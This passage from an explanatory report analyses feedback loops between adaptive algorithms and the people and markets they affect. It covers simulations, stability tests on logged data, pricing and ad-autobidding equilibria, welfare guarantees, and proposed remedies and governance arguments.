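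These are worst cases with many adjustable parameters. The one-parameter music example is easy to solve at any value of e, and real data may have structure that helps. The result is compatible with the no-regret theorem, because a stable mixture can be easy to find when a single stable model is not. The result means that an equilibrium can exist without affecting what a loop does over any realistic period.

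### A bar that learns while its customers learn

The bar simulations by Polenakis and colleagues test these ideas when both the customers and the bar learn. The researchers ran each pairing of customers and bar for 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds, with ten customers and ten random starts. The table gives the average attendance in four of the pairings.

| Customers | Bar | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
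|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average their recent experience | Forecasts demand by regression | 5.60 | 5.72 | 5.74 |
| Update beliefs by Bayes' rule | Forecasts demand by regression | 2.24 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| No-regret learners | Fixed price | 4.70 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| No-regret learners | Q-learning | 5.46 | 7.89 | 8.56 |

A bar that never changed its price lost nearly all its no-regret customers and ended with a small loss. A Q-learning bar, which learned from the results of its prices, kept attracting more of these customers. The two bars looked fairly similar after ten rounds, so a short trial would not have shown most of the difference.

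The no-regret customers and the Q-learning bar were still changing at the end. The bar's profit rose from 15.9 to 36.0 and then 49.0, while the total welfare of the customers and the bar went from 43.9 to 46.8 and back to 42.1. The customers' welfare, which is the total minus the bar's profit, therefore fell from about 28 to 11 and then −7. Over the same period, the variation in attendance between random starts grew relative to average attendance, whereas in most other pairings it shrank or stayed level.

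In a separate run of 300 rounds, these customers' average regret fell from 0.49 to below 0.1. Customers can therefore have low regret while the loop is still moving, as the theorem on averages suggests.

Some of the instability came from something other than mutual adaptation. When customers averaged their recent experience, attendance hardly changed, yet the regression bar's prices varied about nine times as much between random starts after 1,000 rounds as after 100. Polenakis and colleagues think the forecaster was fitting random noise as if it were a response to the bar's prices. With only ten customers and ten random starts, the exact figures are uncertain. The study also didn't vary learning rates, so it doesn't directly test the claim that faster adaptation causes cycling.

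### Signs in logged data

Three consecutive versions of a model can show where a simple loop is heading. Hardt's test divides the latest change by the previous one. With e at 0.25, the music service's settings went from 0 to 1 to 1.25, so the ratio is 0.25/1 = 0.25. The same three values give the stable point, (1 − 0.25 × 0)/(1 − 0.25) = 4/3, before the loop reaches it.

| Changes from round to round | Likely regime | What else could cause this |
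|---|---|---|
| Shrink and keep the same sign | Steady settling | A temporary lull |
| Shrink and alternate in sign | Settling with overshoot | Noise that happens to fade |
| Repeat without shrinking | Cycling | Seasonal demand |
| Grow | Runaway, until a limit intervenes | A growing trend outside the loop |
| Stay bounded without a pattern | Chaos, or random choice at a mixed equilibrium | Ordinary noise |

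With two systems, the ratio must compare changes one full circuit apart, which here means two evenings. Loudspeaker A's volume rose by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 on successive evenings. The single-evening ratios are 0.8 and 0.5, but the ratio over two evenings is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, the product of the two slopes. Real models also contain sampling error. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) shows how to put confidence intervals around retrained models and estimated equilibria when the loop meets the stability condition for several learners.

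Hardt warns that the test can fail if the environment is changing for other reasons. Suppose a model has no effect on its data, but demand grows by 10% a round. Each change is then 1.1 times the last, which looks like a runaway. The dispute over hospital coding has the same problem, since sicker patients and more aggressive software could both make recorded illness rise. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to detect the drift that a model's own predictions cause. An operator who can experiment can check more directly by holding one side fixed. If the other side keeps drifting, mutual adaptation can't be the whole cause.

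The bar simulations also suggest running a loop for longer, to distinguish a resting point from a slow trend, and repeating it from different starts, to see whether the results converge. A company can't rerun its market, but it may be able to compare separate regions.

### Loops with no demonstrated resting point

The evidence of settling is strongest for GANs, because mathematicians have proved that some of them converge when training starts near a fixed point, and researchers can observe the whole training run. For the other six loops, the evidence of a fixed point comes from models and simulations, not from live use.

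In the three-week test on a short-video platform, larger creators' activity was still rising relative to the control group in the final week. In the music-player experiment, participants' behaviour never affected what they heard. The simulated websites nearly stopped changing their profiles, but simulations in which sites rewrite whole pages have not shown that the pages settle.

The study of German petrol stations measured how margins changed after stations adopted pricing software, not whether prices had stopped adjusting. Nobody has checked whether anchor-and-harvest pricing is an equilibrium of the repeated game. The Freelancer.com figures cover only two periods, so they can show that tailoring lost value but not whether the loss is slowing. Saturation in hospital billing codes has been predicted but not yet observed.

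## When the settled state harms people, and what moves it

A loop can harm people without settling, as the clickbait contest does at every step of its bidding cycle. A harmful settled state is also hard to change, because the systems' updates restore it whenever somebody improves on it. How to change it depends on why it harms people, and in the seven loops there are three main reasons.

### Three causes of harm

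In some loops, no metric includes the effect on the people affected. The residents above the two shops are the clearest example. Drivers who buy from petrol stations with pricing software are in much the same position, since the stations' profit includes what drivers pay but not how much money they have left afterwards.

In other loops, a metric does respond to people but also rewards something that is easy to produce and that they dislike. An engagement ranking counts users' clicks and comments, and misleading headlines attract both. A website's profile can win exposure by advertising topics that the site covers badly. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help, because the extra clicks have the same flaw.

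Opposing efforts can also cancel out, wasting the money spent on them. In the escalation game, the hospital and the insurer each spend 3 on software and neither gains. Five equally skilled site owners pay to rewrite their pages, and each keeps the 20% share they started with. This can happen even if every metric is accurate, because the waste comes from the contest.

Some loops combine these causes. An email provider that judges its filter by total errors gives too little weight to honest senders. As the provider and spammers adapt to each other, the filter can then block more of those senders' messages without reducing spam.

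### Opposed metrics that serve people

Conflict between metrics doesn't always harm people. If two sellers of an identical product care only about profit and compete only once, they undercut each other until the price reaches cost. Customers gain, even though neither metric includes their gain, because the easiest way for a seller to raise its own profit is to charge them less. If the sellers compete repeatedly and can punish price cuts, customers can lose all of that gain even though the metrics are the same.

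The effect on people depends on which way each system's own score pushes it, and whether people gain or lose from a step in that direction. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) formalises part of this by separating out a "nonstrategic" component of the players' payoffs, which no player can affect by changing only its own choice. Two games that differ only in this component have the same Nash equilibria, although the players' payoffs may be much higher in one game than in the other.

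### What a slightly quieter shop would cost

On the street with two loudspeakers, A settles at a volume of 2.5 and B at 3. If A drops to 2.4 while B stays at 3, A's score falls from 3.125 to 3.12, a loss of 0.005. The residents' welfare rises from 2.5 to 2.8, a gain of 0.3, which is 60 times A's loss.

The ratio is so large because A's best response is at the top of a smooth curve, where the slope is zero. If A lowers the volume by a small amount d, A loses only d²/2, while the residents gain 3d. With a step of 0.01, A loses 0.00005 and the residents gain 0.03, which is 600 times as much.

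B also loses 0.24, because loud music is less rewarding beside a quieter neighbour. The three changes still add up to a gain of 0.055.

The loss from a small sacrifice isn't always this small. In the clickbait model of Immorlica and colleagues, a creator who can game for free does so as much as the user will accept, so the creator is at a limit, not on a flat peak. With a tolerance of 1, a creator whose quality is 0.6 wins 60% of the time. Cutting gaming by 0.1 lowers that to 55%, a loss of 0.05 for the creator. The user gains 0.1 whenever the item wins, or 0.055 on average, which is hardly more than the creator loses.

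Even an improvement that involves little loss doesn't last if the programs keep running. On the next evening, A responds to B's volume of 3 by returning to 2.5, while B responds to A's 2.4 with 2.92. After four evenings, the volumes are 2.484 and 3, and the residents keep only 0.05 of the 0.3 they gained. A lasting improvement needs a rule, a price or a metric that changes the programs' best responses.

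| Change | A's volume | B's volume | Residents' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Each shop pays residents 0.5 per unit of the other's volume | 2.5 | 3 | 5.25, including 2.75 in payments |
| Rule: no volume above 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Price: each shop pays the city 0.5 per unit of its own volume | 1.25 | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| Metric: each program adds the residents' welfare to its score | 0.56 | 0.89 | 9.5 |

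Charging each shop for the other shop's volume is a nonstrategic change. The payments compensate the residents, but neither shop can reduce its bill by turning down its own music, so the noise stays the same. Charging each shop for its own volume halves both volumes.

The residents do best when both programs count their welfare, but the total for everyone is higher under the charge. Including the money the city collects, that total is 11.41, close to the best possible 11.43. It is 11.04 when the programs count the residents' welfare, because each program still leaves out the effect of its music on the other shop's score.

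### Automated bidding and liquid welfare

A price-of-anarchy guarantee limits how bad an equilibrium can be, but only by the measure of welfare it uses. Automated bidding for online adverts shows how much the choice of measure matters. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that advertisers bought over 90% of digital display ads programmatically in 2025.

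An advertiser sets limits, such as a budget and a minimum return on spending, and a program bids in each auction. In the standard model, the program calculates each bid by multiplying the advertiser's value for the ad slot by the same number. It tries to win as much total value as possible within those limits, without trying to save money.

Researchers usually judge the result by its liquid welfare, which measures how much advertisers would be able and willing to pay for what they get. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the sum of every advertiser's contribution, which is either the advertiser's budget or the value of the ads it wins divided by its required return, whichever is smaller. If an advertiser wins ads worth 100, requires a return of 2 for every 1 spent and has a budget of 40, it contributes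 40, because 40 is less than 100/2.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Aggarwal and co-authors showed in 2019 that equilibria in these auctions reach at least half of the best possible liquid welfare. *Autobidding Auctions in the Presence of User Costs* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof of this bound for advertisers who have no budget limit and only need the total value of their ads to cover what they pay.

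The advertiser who values a slot most uses a program that bids at least that value, so either that advertiser wins the slot or another pays at least that much for it. Across all slots, the best possible welfare is therefore at most the value these advertisers win plus the payments the others make. Neither amount can exceed the welfare at equilibrium, because advertisers don't pay more in total than their ads are worth to them. So the equilibrium must reach at least half of the best possible welfare.

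Equilibria can come close to this limit. Suppose a shoe shop values one slot at 100 and a second at 10, while a bakery values only the second, at 100. Nobody else bids. The shoe shop gets the first slot for free, so its program can overspend on the second. It bids 200 and the bakery bids 100, so the shoe shop wins both slots and pays 100 in total. The bakery's program can't outbid it, because it would then pay 200 for a slot worth 100. The total value is 110, but it would be 200 if the bakery got the second slot.

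The guarantee doesn't always require the loop to settle. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024), a survey, describes a case in which three bidding programs can cycle forever, even if an equilibrium exists. It also reports that one common family of learning programs reaches at least half of the best liquid welfare whether or not they converge.

Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, study bidders who have budgets and care about saving money. They prove upper limits of 2 to 3 on the price of anarchy, depending on the auction format. For second-price auctions, they have to assume that bidders don't persistently overbid. Otherwise, an advertiser who values a slot at 1 could bid 200, and one who values it at 100 could give up and bid 0. The first would then win the slot and pay nothing.

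### The people who see the adverts

Liquid welfare counts what ads are worth to advertisers and leaves out the people who view them. If viewers came to hate every ad but clicked and bought as before, liquid welfare would not change. Dütting and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for shopping sites, where one advertiser can win several slots, and define social welfare as the total value of all bidders. Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026) prove in *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* that one kind of bidding equilibrium earns the platform at least half of the best possible revenue, but this guarantee doesn't cover viewers' welfare either.

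When Deng and colleagues subtract the viewers' cost from welfare, the guarantee drops from a half to zero. Suppose an advertiser without rivals has one ad worth 11 to it that costs viewers 10, and another worth 0.1 that costs viewers 0.9. Showing only the first ad gives the best total welfare, 11 − 10 = 1.

The auction already charges the advertiser for the harm to viewers, but this doesn't stop the program from buying a second ad at a loss. The first ad is worth 11 and costs 10, and the program uses 0.8 of that surplus to cover the loss on the second. Together the ads are worth 11.1 and cost 10.9, so the program stays within its limit, but total welfare falls to 0.2.

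Charging 1.1 times the viewers' cost solves the problem in this example, because the first ad then costs 11 and leaves nothing to spare. With many advertisers, any single multiplier can fail. Deng and colleagues prove that suitable multipliers for each auction restore the guarantee of a half, and that suitable ones for each advertiser guarantee a quarter. These multipliers may be difficult to find in practice, since even the 1.1 in this example depends on the advertiser's private values.

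Shoppers can lose even if they never see an ad. Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu (2023), in *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?*, model sellers who reach some customers through a platform and others through their own shops. The platform knows what each customer would pay, so its ads can offer personal prices. But a customer on the platform can look up a seller's ordinary price, so the advertised price can't exceed it.

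In a version with one seller, suppose customers value a product at anything from 0 to 100, with all values equally common, and it costs nothing to make. Without the platform, the seller charges 50. If half of the customers move to the platform, each gets an offer equal to their own value or the shop price, whichever is lower. The seller's most profitable shop price then rises to about 67, because a higher shop price allows higher offers to the customers who value the product most. Everyone on the platform buys, so the ads reach every possible buyer, but the average customer's gain falls from 12.5 to 5.6.

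In the full model, the platform profits most from managed campaigns, in which it sets the advertised prices and chooses who sees them. Bergemann and colleagues prove that these campaigns match customers to sellers efficiently on the platform but raise prices elsewhere and leave consumers worse off than an auction would.

### The seven loops side by side

| Loop | Each side's metric | Does it settle? | Who pays | Evidence | Remedy tested |
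|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds and creators | Engagement; exposure | In some models | Users | Models; weak support from survey data | Showing some users a wider range of new videos, in a live test |
| Recommenders and users | Engagement; a better future feed | In models, if users keep to one clicking rule | Users who can't plan far ahead | Models; an experiment on behaviour, not harm | An agent that corrects platforms' claims, in simulations |
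| AI search and websites | Answer quality; exposure | Nearly, in one simulation | People who ask questions | Simulations with real documents and queries | Using records of past deliveries, in simulations |
| Pricing programs | Profit on both sides | Some combinations do | Customers | Petrol-station data; simulated markets | Deducting expected legal damages from profit, in simulations |
| Billing and claims review | Payments collected; premiums less claims and review costs | In a model | Mainly premium payers | A model; claims data from interested parties | None |
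| Job applications | A job for little effort; able workers for little reading | In a model | Able applicants | Data from one platform; simulations | Combining several screening models, in an experiment |
| Generators and detectors | Passing as real; telling real from fake | GANs can, with a penalty | Honest senders and students; nobody outside in GAN training | Proofs for GANs; tests of detectors | A penalty that stabilises GAN training |

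### Comparing the remedies

The best live evidence is for changing how a platform allocates attention. It comes from the three-week test on a short-video platform, though that test measured likes per view rather than users' welfare.

Lee and Sundaram (2026), in *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks*, propose a larger change. A program bids on each author's behalf for places in followers' feeds, and a tax reduces the budgets of authors whose posts are misleading or toxic. In their simulations, compared with other ranking methods, the auctions increased the value of the attention authors received by 36.3% on a real network's structure and 31.4% on artificial ones. The auction is designed to serve authors, so this doesn't show that readers benefit. The model also gives each author a fixed average post quality, so the tax can change which posts people see but not how authors write.

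Lee and Sundaram measure the welfare of authors, readers, the platform and society separately, which makes conflicts between them visible. Suppose every post is worth 0.5 to a reader, and reading the Rth post takes effort worth ((R − 1)/10)². A reader who fully accounts for the effort stops after eight posts, with a welfare of 2.6. One who counts only 60% of the next post's effort reads ten and ends with 2.15. The platform's measure, total views, rises from 8 to 10.

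The largest improvements in the models come from changing a metric, such as when the clickbait platform ranks by quality instead of engagement. A real platform would first have to measure quality, which the live test didn't attempt. Deducting expected legal damages from profit worked in simulated markets, but a real seller would have to want to make that deduction or face a credible threat of having to pay damages.

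Checking claims afterwards avoids some of these problems, because a site can promise anything but can't easily fake a record of useful documents. Of the remedies tested only in simulation, Delivery-Evidence Credit, which uses records of past citations, has some of the best support. This method works because the search engine soon finds out whether it can cite a document. A hospital's diagnosis codes are harder to check because an auditor has to read the patient's chart.

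Being able to leave protects people only up to the value of their alternative. In the clickbait model, leaving is worth 0 to users, and creators give them no more than that. If another platform offered users 0.3, creators on the first would have to give them at least 0.3. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a platform that ranks by engagement may lose users in the long run if it has competitors. An agent that compares platforms can make switching easier, but in simulations, such an agent left some users worse off.

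The law can protect people whom no operator has a reason to count, but there is little evidence of how well it works in these loops. The RealPage settlement and California's pricing law are recent, and even if rents fell, it would be hard to show why. When two sides' efforts cancel out, a law that restrains only one side mostly moves money to the other. In the escalation game, only a ban on both sides' software would save the full 6.

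Bergemann and colleagues compare two possible rules for advertising platforms. Barring a platform from basing its advertised prices on sellers' prices elsewhere would lower prices on the platform. Restricting its use of personal data would lower prices in sellers' own shops, but some customers who value a product least would lose their discounts and stop buying it.

### Negotiating which equilibrium to select

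If a game has several equilibria, people could try to reach a better one without changing any metric. In June 2026, Trivedi and colleagues argued that societies have to negotiate which equilibrium to select, and they call this cooperation. It can include competition, and it never has to end, because each new system changes the options. They warn that releasing a powerful optimiser can tip a society into a worse equilibrium, and that habits and infrastructure can then make it hard to leave. In their view, no single system should choose for everyone, even if it could predict the results, because people need to be able to challenge decisions that affect them.

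This argument depends on who takes part in the negotiation, as repeated pricing shows. When sellers set prices repeatedly, a price at cost and a monopoly price can both be equilibria, so which one they settle on matters a great deal to customers. But if only the sellers negotiate, they will choose the monopoly price, and the negotiation is a cartel.

Choosing among equilibria also can't help when there is only one, as in the escalation game and on the street with two loudspeakers, so somebody has to change the game. Trivedi and colleagues do call for institutions that alter incentives, but that goes beyond selection.

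Even when a better equilibrium exists, it may be hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether an automated-bidding market has an equilibrium even slightly better than the guaranteed half. No method can do this efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is a worst-case result, so a platform might still find improvements in an ordinary market.

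Trivedi and colleagues respond to the objection, among others, that a capable enough system could predict how everyone will adapt. They reply that people react to predictions, and that a system modelling its rivals' models of itself has to stop at some depth. This is a good argument against perfect foresight, but partial foresight can still help, as it did for the spam filters that anticipated spammers' responses.

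Another objection is that competition will eliminate uncooperative systems. One reply is that competition favours cooperation only under certain conditions, including repeated dealings between identifiable partners and ways to punish bad behaviour. In pricing, however, repeated dealings and punishment also allow sellers to keep prices high, so cooperation among the systems in a loop can come at the expense of everyone else.

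Critics might also prefer a single well-aligned system, which should be easier to oversee than many interacting ones. Trivedi and colleagues point out that a single system would still meet people, institutions and other programs that adapt to it, and that it would have no backup if its alignment were slightly wrong. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on testing a system in isolation, but it doesn't show that many systems would be easier to control.

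They argue against relying on cooperative training or existing law, because training usually uses a fixed measure of good behaviour and a capable system can look for gaps in rules faster than regulators can close them. They compare AI with cars and medicines, noting that governments came to require safety features in cars and clinical trials for medicines instead of relying on lawsuits after the harm. A comparable test for AI would place a system among people and programs that respond to it, and its designers would have to specify which equilibrium they meant to measure.

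The last objection is that AI has not yet caused a catastrophic failure of coordination. Trivedi and colleagues cite polarisation and high prices as harms that have already happened, and argue that waiting for conclusive evidence could let a bad equilibrium become entrenched. Evidence from the German petrol stations supports part of this reply, since a short trial would have ended before their margins began to rise.
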